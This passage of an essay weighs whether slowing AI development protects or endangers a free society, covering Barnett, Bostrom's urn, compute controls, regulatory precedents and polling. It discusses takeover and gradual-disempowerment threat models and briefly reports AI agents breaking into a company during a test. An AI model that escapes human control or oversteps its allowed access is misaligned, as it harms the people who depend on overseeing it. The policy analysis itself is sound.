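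The administration has also tried to keep the states from regulating. Thierer had proposed a "learning period" in which states would pass no new AI laws, and in May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban. The Senate removed it by 99 to 1. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Developers are freer if they don't have to follow fifty sets of rules, but people in California lose some freedom if they can no longer regulate a technology that changes their working lives.

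### What people lose by waiting

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a long pause in AI development would be very hard to enforce, and he also objects that a pause would delay AI's benefits. If AI can do almost any job, the effect would be like adding an enormous number of workers to the economy, and he thinks people could become richer by several orders of magnitude. AI might also cure diseases and slow ageing, and anyone who dies before these benefits arrive would miss them.

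About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, then by a rough calculation each year of delay would lead to about 20 million more deaths, and a six-week delay to more than two million. This assumes that the delay postpones every cure by the same amount of time. But when one company postpones training one model, its rivals carry on, and a new drug still needs years of trials. The calculation therefore fits a ten-year worldwide halt much better than Anthropic's delay.

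In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett examines why so many people treat this loss as negligible. They reason that delay reduces the chance of extinction, and that the future could hold so many people that even a small reduction outweighs the shorter lives of everyone now alive. Barnett objects that anyone who counts welfare this impartially should also count the welfare of AI systems. If AI replaced humanity and went on to live well, such a person couldn't simply assume that the future had lost all its value. Someone who cares about humans in particular can avoid this conclusion, but then she should also care a great deal about the humans alive today, who would miss the cures if AI were delayed.

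An AI catastrophe would also kill the people alive today, which offers a way out of the dilemma. Even someone who cares only about them has to weigh the years they would lose by waiting against the chance that they all die early. Economists have built models to make this comparison.

Barnett also says little in this argument about what kind of society is good. If a dictatorship could develop the cures five years sooner than a democracy, we should prefer the dictatorship if only wealth and years of life count. So a person who wants fast AI development for the sake of freedom needs a reason to think that growth and freedom go together.

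### Whether growth keeps societies open

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman argues that people judge how well they are doing against their own past and against the people around them. When most families live better than they did ten years ago, they worry less about their rank and don't mind much if newcomers or minorities rise too. When their incomes stall, they can feel successful only by staying ahead of somebody else. The rate of growth therefore matters more than the level of wealth, and even a rich country may become intolerant if it stops growing.

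Friedman supports this with the history of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. In the poor years before the mid-1890s, southern American states began to take the vote away from black citizens, and hostility to immigrants grew. The long boom after 1945 brought the civil rights laws and an immigration law that no longer ranked people by national origin. When wages stagnated after 1973, tolerance declined again. Friedman acknowledges that the Great Depression is the large exception, since Americans responded to it with the New Deal. The 1920s also fit the idea poorly, because average incomes rose quickly for most of the decade, yet the Ku Klux Klan flourished and Congress shut out most immigrants, although farmers shared little of the growth. There are so few episodes, and so much room to decide when each one begins, that this history can make the idea plausible but can't really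 test it.

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared ran a stricter test of a related idea in "Income and Democracy" (2008). Rich countries are usually more democratic than poor ones, but something older, such as the way a colony was first governed, might have made them both rich and democratic. To deal with this, the four economists followed many countries from 1960 to 2000 and asked whether a country became more democratic after it became richer. Their basic equation was:

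*d*<sub>it</sub> = *α* *d*<sub>i,t−1</sub> + *γ* *y*<sub>i,t−1</sub> + *μ*<sub>t</sub> + *δ*<sub>i</sub> + *u*<sub>it</sub>

Here *d* is the democracy score of country *i* in period *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *y* is the logarithm of its income per person five years earlier. *μ* captures events that affect every country at once, *δ* captures permanent differences between countries, and *u* is chance. If income promotes democracy, *γ* should be positive.

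When they left out *δ*, *γ* was about 0.07, so a doubling of income went with a rise of about 0.05 in the democracy score. When they included it, *γ* fell to about 0.01 and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. They also looked at changes in income that came from a country's earlier savings rate or from the fortunes of its trading partners, and again found no sign that income caused democracy. But the estimate of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.035, so the data are consistent with anything from a small negative effect to one as large as the original 0.07. The study therefore removes the best-known evidence that wealth brings democracy, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that wealth sometimes does.

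It also tests something different from what Friedman claims, because a country can become more or less tolerant while its elections stay the same. Wealth may protect a democracy even if it doesn't create one. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Turkey has since become much less democratic at a higher income than that, so the protection isn't complete.

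Newer research supports Friedman's mechanism better than his historical account. Chinoy, Nunn, Sequeira and Stantcheva, in "Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences" (2023), surveyed about 20,000 Americans on whether one group can gain only at another's expense. People whose families had moved up over the generations were less likely to think so, and data from many countries show the same for people who grew up during fast growth. Zero-sum thinkers wanted tighter limits on immigration, as Friedman would expect, but they also wanted more redistribution, which few people would call a threat to an open society.

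Carl-Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist and historian, told the World Economic Forum's podcast that stagnation makes people believe another person's gain must be their loss, and that this will probably get worse if AI fails to raise growth. He also told Chicago Booth that China and the United States may both be heading for stagnation, and that both are centralising power. However, if centralised power slows growth, then free countries may grow because they are free, and faster growth would not by itself make a country freer. China's economy grew very fast for decades after 1978, but its people still can't remove their rulers.

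### Growth made mostly by machines

This evidence comes from economies in which people did the work. It may not apply to growth produced mostly by machines, and such growth may not be very fast. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts growth forecasts of 10 to 20 per cent a year because he argues that a shortage of intelligence isn't what holds economies back. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested that AI could soon bring clean water to poor cities. Fukuyama replies that engineers already know how to build a good water system. The obstacles, he says, are residents who don't want higher bills, workers who fear for their jobs, and in some places armed gangs that resell water at extortionate prices. He also thinks inventors will always have to build things and watch them fail.

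His claim that rich economies growing at 10 per cent would soon run out of land, water and energy is less convincing, because growth can come from better products as well as from more material. But some supporters of progress share his doubts about speed. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, the pro-growth writer James Pethokoukis dismisses *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American economy grows by 50 per cent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 per cent a year through 2037. Cowen himself expects human bottlenecks to limit AI's effect, raising growth from about 2 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, according to a talk description quoted in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026).

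If Cowen is right, AI would make people about 28 per cent richer after fifty years than they would be without it. A one-year delay would leave them only about half a per cent poorer afterwards, and a ten-year delay about 5 per cent poorer. Those losses are real, but they make a weak case against a short pause. If AI instead raised annual growth from 2 to 20 per cent, a one-year delay would leave people about 15 per cent poorer for as long as the boom lasted. So the economic case for speed is strongest if AI changes the economy so quickly that courts, schools and voters have trouble keeping up.

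Very fast growth might not have the effect Friedman describes, either. In *AI 2040*, employment falls to 12 per cent. A family living on a public dividend could still see its income double, and by Friedman's account it might feel generous towards its neighbours. But it would owe that income to whoever sets the dividend, and it would have missed what Phelps values most. Cowen and Balwit (2025), in *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, expect AI to bring unprecedented flourishing and a crisis over what it means to be a person.

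Oil states are the nearest thing to a precedent, because their governments can get rich without much work from their citizens. Michael Ross, in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), found that oil states were less democratic than other countries with similar incomes. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks AI could create a superabundant world with more freedom than people have ever had. But he warns that AI may not resemble earlier automation, because it replaces thinking and can spread worldwide.

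## The argument that a long pause would need an authoritarian regime

Barnett has another objection to a long pause, which is that governments could keep one going only by building a police state. He made this argument in the 2023 debate, where he counted an open-ended pause as indefinite only if its legal limits delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. By advanced AI he meant AI that can do nearly all intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. He thought there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose such limits, so he took the idea seriously as a forecast. His argument goes roughly like this:

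1. Advanced AI would make any country that builds it extremely rich, so every country has a strong reason to break a ban.
2. Building it keeps getting cheaper, because chips and methods improve.
3. A lasting ban must therefore reach smaller and smaller groups, and must eventually stop people from publishing ideas that make AI cheaper.
4. Only something like a world government with police powers and close surveillance could do that everywhere for long.
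5. Such a government would change people's habits and institutions, and these changes would outlast the ban.

A ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, and lifting the ban would not undo all the harm.

Barnett supports the first premise by comparing AI to tax havens. Governments would collect more if every country kept its taxes on capital high, but a country that cuts its rate attracts money from the others, and repeated international efforts have not stopped this. He thinks the temptation to break an AI ban would be far stronger, because a country that did so might within a decade become richer than the rest of the world combined. But a government that cuts taxes does not risk destroying itself. Leaders who thought superintelligence might escape their control would have reason to fear their own project as well as their neighbours'. So the first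 premise is true only of governments that expect AI to go well. On the other hand, a single country that built superintelligence could change everyone's situation, whereas the world can tolerate a few tax havens.

The second premise relies partly on Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing the human brain does. From this, Barnett infers that people could eventually train human-level AI with about $1 million of compute at 2023 prices. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, at that rate prices could return to their old level in about a decade. Algorithmic progress is even harder to stop, because researchers can find improvements with small experiments and share them in a paper. Barnett therefore thinks the police would have to suppress what people normally regard as free speech.

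Barnett supports the last premise with the example of East Germany. He says East and West had similar political cultures before Germany was divided, yet decades after reunification people in the East are much more likely to vote for socialists. This is weak evidence, because the economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed in 2020 that the two regions already differed in many ways before the Second World War, and that about a fifth of the East's population fled west before the Berlin Wall went up. Voting for a socialist is also a normal use of political freedom. Surveys of whether East Germans trust their neighbours or the courts would be better evidence of the damage Barnett fears.

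Barnett admits that a global AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, and says he would accept the police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he wants strong evidence first. He cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist in the First World War, who argued between 1945 and 1948 for threatening Moscow with a nuclear strike unless it accepted a world government. Russell later changed his mind, and the nuclear war he feared has not happened. In 2023 Barnett thought the case for an AI catastrophe was abstract and had little to do with how real systems behaved. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, which adds to the evidence but does not show that a catastrophe is imminent.

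### Bostrom's urn

Barnett's picture of the police state comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

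Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few people can get. If bombs were that easy to make, a handful of people in every country would use them. Governments might confiscate glass, raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario because in the other, law and order collapse altogether.

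His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes;
- the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake;
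- people have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as 15 per cent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

The remedy depends on the danger. If a new weapon gave a great advantage to whichever country struck first, the world would need a body strong enough to restrain states, and domestic surveillance would not help. If anyone could make the weapon in a kitchen, states would have to catch people before they used it. For that case, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. If the software flags something suspicious, an officer looks at the feed and may send a police unit. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per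 person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

Bostrom's claim is conditional, though people often read it as a proposal. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks nobody should be confident that it doesn't. He says the possibility gives us one reason to want more surveillance and stronger global government, and that the strength of this reason depends on how probable a black ball is. He does not judge whether it outweighs the opposing reasons, one of which is that political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology captured a world government. He also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous materials in biology laboratories.

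However, Bostrom doubts that governments can wait until they see a black ball. A surveillance system would take years to build, and the warning might come only hours before the disaster. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but he concedes that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later ruler could switch on. Still, he argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would start in a crisis.

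Training the strongest AI models takes huge numbers of expensive chips, so AI is not yet much like the bomb made of glass and batteries. Bostrom thinks restricting materials can work well when they are scarce. Barnett's argument depends on AI becoming something people can build with ordinary equipment. If that never happens, a government could enforce a ban without watching what everyone does at home.

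### Doubts about the watchers

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) argues that a global surveillance state might not reduce existential risk and could even increase it. His main reason is that a state which can prevent a disaster may not want to. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet nearly every country pays them because a small, organised group benefits. A state that watches everyone does not need to stop pandemics to stay rich and powerful, and it might even start one to keep its position. Tabarrok would rather people invent many things quickly, so that they find protections such as better vaccines and masks along with the dangers.

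His point about motives is good, but rulers can die in pandemics too, which gives them a stronger reason to prevent pandemics than to abolish farm subsidies. His hope for protective inventions is less well founded. Even if a virus and its vaccine were discovered on the same day, a single release of the virus could cause a disaster before the vaccine reached billions of people. And if somebody invented a cheap, reliable defence against the kitchen bomb, the bomb would no longer be a black ball in Bostrom's sense.

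The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom had said almost nothing about the downsides of stronger government because he thought people already knew them. Hanson objected that anyone who looks for new benefits of government in strange futures should look just as hard for new harms. He also worried that policies designed for extreme and unlikely cases would go badly. And he had seen no data showing that individuals or small groups were becoming able to do more damage. That is a fair objection to people who claim they are, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a black ball could arrive without any such trend.

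Helen Toner, in *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*, objects to the kind of society these measures would produce. She classes surveillance, licensing and limits on the number of AI projects as stasist in Postrel's sense. She takes the risks from AI seriously but wants responses that leave room for experiment and risk-taking. Her objection would apply even if the people running the surveillance were competent and honest. But the label is too broad here, as it was in Postrel's book. It groups licensing five large companies with making people wear cameras around their necks, though only the cameras would intrude on most people's lives. Even Barnett, who feared a police state, was sympathetic to requiring licences for the deployment of powerful AI.

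### Why chips are harder to control than uranium

Supporters of strict limits on compute often point out that governments already control uranium without oppressing anyone. David Schneider-Joseph, who advised the American government on export controls for AI chips, rejects this comparison in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. Uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can follow it from the mine to the power station to make sure nobody diverts it, without needing to know how people use the electricity. But the same AI chip can help design a drug, translate a novel or train a dangerous model, so inspectors who want to stop only the dangerous use have to find out what people are computing.

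Schneider-Joseph had hoped to find a technical way around this that would detect only the dangerous uses and keep everything else private. After months of looking, he concluded that there probably wasn't one. His expertise makes this worth taking seriously, but one expert's failed search can't show that nobody will ever succeed. He accepts some export controls and some rules that make sellers check who their customers are. But he argues that the risk of tyranny rises with the severity of the controls, so nobody should assume that a strict regime would bring safety without this risk. Whoever ran it would control a resource that the whole economy needed. He thinks such people could use that control to make their power permanent, in a period when many democracies are weakening, and that the result might be worse than having no future at all.

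Uranium controls are a poor precedent for regulating what anyone may run on a chip, but a better one for regulating very large collections of chips. A government that inspected only data centres costing hundreds of millions of dollars would not need to inspect a student's computer. Its inspectors would still see a lot of legitimate business, since a large data centre may serve thousands of customers who are not training anything. How well inspections could protect those customers' privacy depends on technical details, and how long large data centres remain necessary depends on Barnett's second premise.

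In 2026 Hanson applied a similar worry to AI, pointing out that the number of countries, firms and other organisations able to make, buy or rent powerful AI was rising fast. A worldwide ban would have to restrain all of them. Nuclear weapons are again the obvious counterexample, since no world government was needed to limit them to nine countries, but the materials for a bomb have stayed scarce for eighty years. Hanson also has less to lose than most people if a ban fails, because he thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone soon and because he would place a high value on a successful AI civilisation even if it contained no humans.

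### Would governments go that far?

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI policy researcher, replied to Barnett that people and states would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted tyranny. If so, Barnett's premises show that a lasting ban would fail, not that it would oppress anyone. Barnett had anticipated this reply and said we should think less of an indefinite pause either way. That is true, but failure and tyranny are mostly mutually exclusive, so a critic shouldn't count the full harm of both against the same policy.

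Belrose thought governments would probably never achieve a worldwide pause, but that if they did, the chance of tyranny would be roughly 30 to 40 per cent. She put the existential risk from a technical failure to align AI at only 1 or 2 per cent, so she considered such a pause far more dangerous than the problem it was meant to solve. If only one attempt in ten led to an enforced worldwide ban, an attempt would add 3 or 4 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. The expected safety benefit of the ban would also fall to a tenth, so a low chance of success doesn't make the ban itself a better trade-off. The low chance matters more to someone who hopes an attempt will do good in other ways, for example by gaining a few years for safety research. Stein-Perlman expected most of the benefit to come from outcomes like that.

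States can end up somewhere between giving up on a ban and taking total control. The United States has imprisoned huge numbers of people for drug offences without stopping the drug trade. A ban on AI could similarly lead to raids and informers that made people less free while the research continued in secret. Governments can also become more oppressive one step at a time, since each new power looks small beside those they already have. Bostrom thinks societies might drift most of the way to full surveillance simply because it is convenient.

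Barnett added that totalitarianism isn't a fanciful danger. He noted that political units have tended to grow, from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. About 26 per cent of the world's people live in closed autocracies, and the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao were among the most influential of the last century. But none of those regimes arose to enforce a ban on a technology, and none governed the world. To bring every country under one police state, somebody would probably have to defeat several nuclear powers or persuade them to give up their independence. Barnett recognised that this might take a war. Belrose also feared war, and quoted the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. A war over enforcement seems a more immediate danger than a world government, because two hostile countries would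 be enough to start a war.

### Short pauses and ordinary regulation

Most of Barnett's premises concern the long term, and he says he is quite uncertain about the merits of a brief pause. The length of a pause matters because training gets cheaper over time, as his own figures show. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition halved about every nine months. If chip prices also halve every two and a half years, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $27 million after three years and about $6,000 after ten. A government that wanted to stop people building it would have to watch companies and well-funded laboratories after three years, and almost everyone after ten.

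The ten-year figure depends heavily on algorithmic progress continuing at full speed during a ban. If chips got cheaper but algorithms didn't improve, the system would still cost about $60 million after ten years. People who expect a ban to work say that money and talent would leave the field, so algorithms would improve much more slowly.

Some supporters of a pause would start with far less than a worldwide halt. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he would favour a ban even if domestic enforcement was weak at first, there was no prospect of international enforcement, and the ban did nothing to slow chip production or improvements in algorithms. He hoped it would show other countries how serious the danger was, though he had very low confidence in this view. Such a ban would not require a police state, but some AI development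 would continue despite it, and by Barnett's reasoning the amount would grow every year.

Other supporters do want permanent restrictions. Manheim wanted strong, permanent limits on dangerous AI and permanent oversight of any system that nobody had rigorously shown to be safe. He would allow AI that experts judged safe in a particular use, much as governments ban nuclear tests but let laboratories study nuclear power. Barnett can reply that developers may need decades to prove a system safe, so a pause that began as temporary would probably continue. But he defines an indefinite pause as one lasting at least ten years, while his argument that a ban would require a police state is about bans lasting more than a few decades. A fifteen-year ban could meet his definition and end before it needed anything like a world government.

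Even a long ban might be much less drastic than Barnett imagines. Between 1978 and 2013, American companies did not start building a single nuclear power plant that they later finished, partly because regulators kept adding requirements until new plants cost too much. The rest of the economy kept growing, and people with no interest in reactors hardly noticed. Yet in 1978, many people expected nuclear power to supply most of the country's electricity, and they might have thought such a halt would take a war or a dictatorship. AI regulation could stop development as nuclear regulation did. Companies would find approval too slow and expensive, and investors would put their money elsewhere, without the government making anyone wear a camera. Research doesn't simply move abroad, because new technologies usually come from a few places with the right mix of skilled people, money and law, and such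 places are hard to recreate.

Barnett accepts some of this. He lists strict regulation as one way an indefinite pause could happen, and he thinks existing institutions might hold AI back for about fifty years. The disagreement is mostly about much longer bans, such as one lasting a thousand years. A ban that long may depend less on police than on whether each generation believes in it, since a police state can also collapse when its own officials stop believing in it.

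The nuclear comparison has two weaknesses. People can copy a trained AI model by downloading a file, which they can't do with a reactor. Nuclear power also offered no prospect of making one country richer than all the others combined. If leaders come to believe that AI does, they may be much less willing to accept an expensive approval process than they were with power stations. Countries could also run secret AI programmes. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and kept developing them, even though it had less to gain from them than Barnett thinks a country could gain from AI.

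## The case that slowing AI protects a free society

Barnett fears that a long ban would harm freedom. Many supporters of a slowdown care about freedom as much as he does, but they think fast development is the greater threat to freedom because it could kill people or leave them with no say over their own affairs.

### Survival and human control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the starkest version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing its goals line by line, and nobody can yet read its goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured people who had many children but produced people who like sweet food and invented sweeteners with no calories. They argue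 that training could similarly produce a superintelligence with goals its makers never intended. Even without hating anyone, it would use the world's energy and materials to pursue those goals, and people couldn't stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. If they are right, fast development would end human life, and with it free speech, free markets and Mill's experiments of living. But the strength of this argument depends on the estimate of risk, and Belrose put the existential risk from misaligned AI at only 1 or 2 per cent. People often accept small risks of death for the sake of freedom, for example when they join a protest against a dictator. So even though extinction would end all freedom, it doesn't follow that every reduction in risk is worth every loss of liberty.

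In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argued from a less extreme view of the danger. She observed that people who feared extinction would spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it hopeless to persuade others not to build a bad one. She thought slowing down was probably right. She also denied that this made anyone an enemy of technology, since a person can look forward to new inventions and still not want radioactive toothpaste. Her position fits Postrel's outlook better than it may seem to, because a dynamic society needs people who reject bad ideas as well as people who propose new ones.

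People can survive without being free, however. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill. People who lived comfortably under AI systems they could not correct would be in a similar position, and they might also depend on the goodwill of whoever owned the systems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, wants to prevent both accidents in which nobody controls advanced AI and its use by governments to oppress their own people. A slowdown that prevented the accidents by giving a few officials sole control of AI would not address the risk of oppression.

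### Losing influence without a takeover

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system ever rebelled. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also serve people because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and this need gives people influence even where they have few formal rights. AI could remove it in stages:

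1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at most work, including management and administration.
2. Firms that replace their staff outcompete firms that don't. Wages shrink as a share of income, so the economy responds less to what ordinary people want to buy.
3. Governments collect most of their taxes from businesses that AI systems run, and use AI systems as officials, police and soldiers. A strike or a revolt then costs them much less.
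4. AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and many people rely on them for advice and company. People have less influence over which ideas spread.
5. These changes reinforce one another. Rich firms with hardly any human staff lobby governments that depend on their taxes, and AI-written media persuade voters to accept the result.

In the end, people might still vote and own property, but their choices would have little effect, and they would have no way to regain their influence.

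Suppose a town council lets an AI system draft its budget. In the first year the councillors check every figure, and the residents are pleased because the town saves money. Ten years later the budget rests on forecasts that no councillor can follow. The residents can still vote the council out, but the new councillors would have to use the same system, because a neighbouring town kept its human accountants and its taxes rose so much that its employers left. Every decision was sensible for the people who made it, and nobody seized power.

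Some historical evidence supports the idea that people get rights when rulers need or fear them. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in "Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?" (2000) that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote mainly to head off revolution. A government with loyal robot police would have less to fear from a crowd. But retired people do little paid work and rarely riot, and politicians in every democracy still court them. This suggests that votes can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. In those democracies, though, human officials still count the votes and human soldiers would probably refuse an order to cancel an election, so we can't infer from their example how safe retired people would be without those officials and soldiers.

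Another objection is that AI systems which did what their owners wanted would warn them about all this and help prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues think that isn't enough, because an AI system can faithfully serve one firm or government while competition drives firms and governments towards an outcome none of them would choose. The town's system might warn the councillors that they were becoming dependent on it, but they would still have to worry about losing employers to the next town.

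Francis Fukuyama doubts that superintelligence would make economies grow very fast, but he now takes the danger to humanity more seriously than he once did. In his essay "Delegation and Destruction", he bases this change of mind on how organisations work. Ministries and armies delegate authority to people lower down, who know more about what is happening and can react sooner. Fukuyama expects them to give more and more authority to AI agents for the same reason. His argument doesn't require anyone to accept Yudkowsky and Soares's account of what AI systems would want, though one scholar's change of mind isn't new data about AI.

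An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that AI agents could give a handful of firms unprecedented leverage over the state and fill public debate with so much machine-made material that real people withdraw from it. It also discusses how the same technology might relieve some pressures on democracy.

A slower pace would give people more time to notice such changes and respond. For example, legislators could change the tax system before wages shrank, or specify which public decisions a person must always make. But gradual disempowerment depends on how people use AI as well as on how capable it is. If governments only stopped companies from training stronger models, employers could keep replacing people with existing models. This argument may therefore support limits on what people hand over to AI more strongly than it supports a pause in training.

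### Restraint by ordinary law

Supporters of a slowdown also argue that restraint doesn't require a police state. The newsletter Slow Boring points out that an unregulated electricity market would cause unacceptable pollution and death, yet nobody calls people who want to regulate it "electricity doomers". In March 2019 the American government grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people. No airline could carry passengers on it in the United States for twenty months, and the government enforced this without monitoring private communications.

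Drug companies face stricter rules: they must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. Congress introduced the safety requirement in 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. Such rules do reduce freedom, because companies need permission to sell. But companies can challenge the regulator in court, newspapers can criticize its decisions, and voters can elect legislators who will change the law. Soon after President Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023, Lawfare complained that the American public had more oversight of the construction of an apartment building than of the most powerful AI models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

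Grace lists many valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. Her best example is the genetic modification of human beings. It might make a country more competitive, but hardly any country pursues it, and this restraint didn't require a treaty. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. This example counts against Barnett's premise that every country would have a strong reason to break a ban on AI. However, a company can profit from a new AI model within months, while a country that modified its children would wait twenty years for them to start work.

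Grace also cites penicillin as evidence that economic forces are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing huge numbers of people. This example helps her case less than genetic modification does, because nobody was holding penicillin back. Once people understood what it could do, they mass-produced it within about five years, and governments already understand a good deal about what AI can do.

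Grace's examples also show that ordinary regulation can do harm. She says American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. They did this under ordinary law in a democracy, and hardly any voters knew about it. If a vaccine had prevented even a tenth of strep A deaths for twenty years, it would have saved a million people.

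Drug and aviation rules also work within one country, but AI companies compete across borders. Grace uses a simple game to show why countries might hold back without a world government. Each of two countries has ten units of wealth, and it costs one unit to build powerful AI. If anyone builds it, there is a probability *p* that everybody loses everything. If the world survives and only one country has built it, that country takes the other's ten units. The average results for your country are:

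| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

With *p* at 50 per cent, a country that builds alone gets −1, which is worse than if both hold back. But if its rival builds, it gets −6 by building and −10 by holding back. Each country therefore does best by copying the other, and both can hold back if each trusts the other to do so. If *p* is below 45 per cent, each should build whatever the other does, and if it is above 90 per cent, each should hold back whatever the other does.

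Grace says that she made the numbers up, and that extinction would be much worse than ten times the cost of a research programme. Assuming a worse extinction in the game lowers the 45 per cent threshold but not the 90 per cent one, because once the rival builds, you face the same risk of extinction whether you build or not. Even so, restraint without a world government depends on leaders who fear a catastrophe and believe that their rivals fear it too. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, and a leader who believes that will want to build regardless of what his rival does.

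The comparison with aviation also supports some slowdowns better than others. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban under which nobody could keep more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring, or publish research on more efficient AI methods. Aviation law doesn't forbid engineers to publish better wing designs. The nearest precedent is probably the American law on nuclear weapons, which since 1946 has treated certain information about their design as secret even if a private citizen works it out alone. American courts have never fully settled whether the constitution allows this. Supporters of licences for frontier companies can therefore point to the regulation of drugs and aircraft, but Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue that the danger justifies something more like wartime secrecy.

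Governments can also slow AI without passing a general law. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to block Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Liron Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, welcomed this because it proved that a government could stop an AI model, though he thought the officials had acted clumsily and from bad motives. His interviewer, Prakash Narayanan, agreed that technology companies had been deluded to think nobody would touch them. But he called the block "a little bit of a small tyranny", since unstructured regulation can look selective and vengeful. Anyone who wants a slowdown for the sake of freedom should share his worry. Aircraft makers know in advance which tests they must pass. But if officials single out one AI model without a general rule, other companies can only guess how to avoid the same treatment, and may decide that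 the surest way is to please the president.

### The right to decline a technology

If people govern themselves, they can presumably refuse a technology as well as adopt one. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, applies this idea by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition means that even if scientists agreed superintelligence was safe, developers would have to wait for public support. The signatories included Bengio, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

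Americans seem to want more caution. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, 80 per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5 per cent supported fast development with little regulation.

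Other polls asked about AI in general. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half said they were more concerned than excited, 10 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 38 per cent felt both equally. When NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters in March 2026, 57 per cent thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent thought the opposite.

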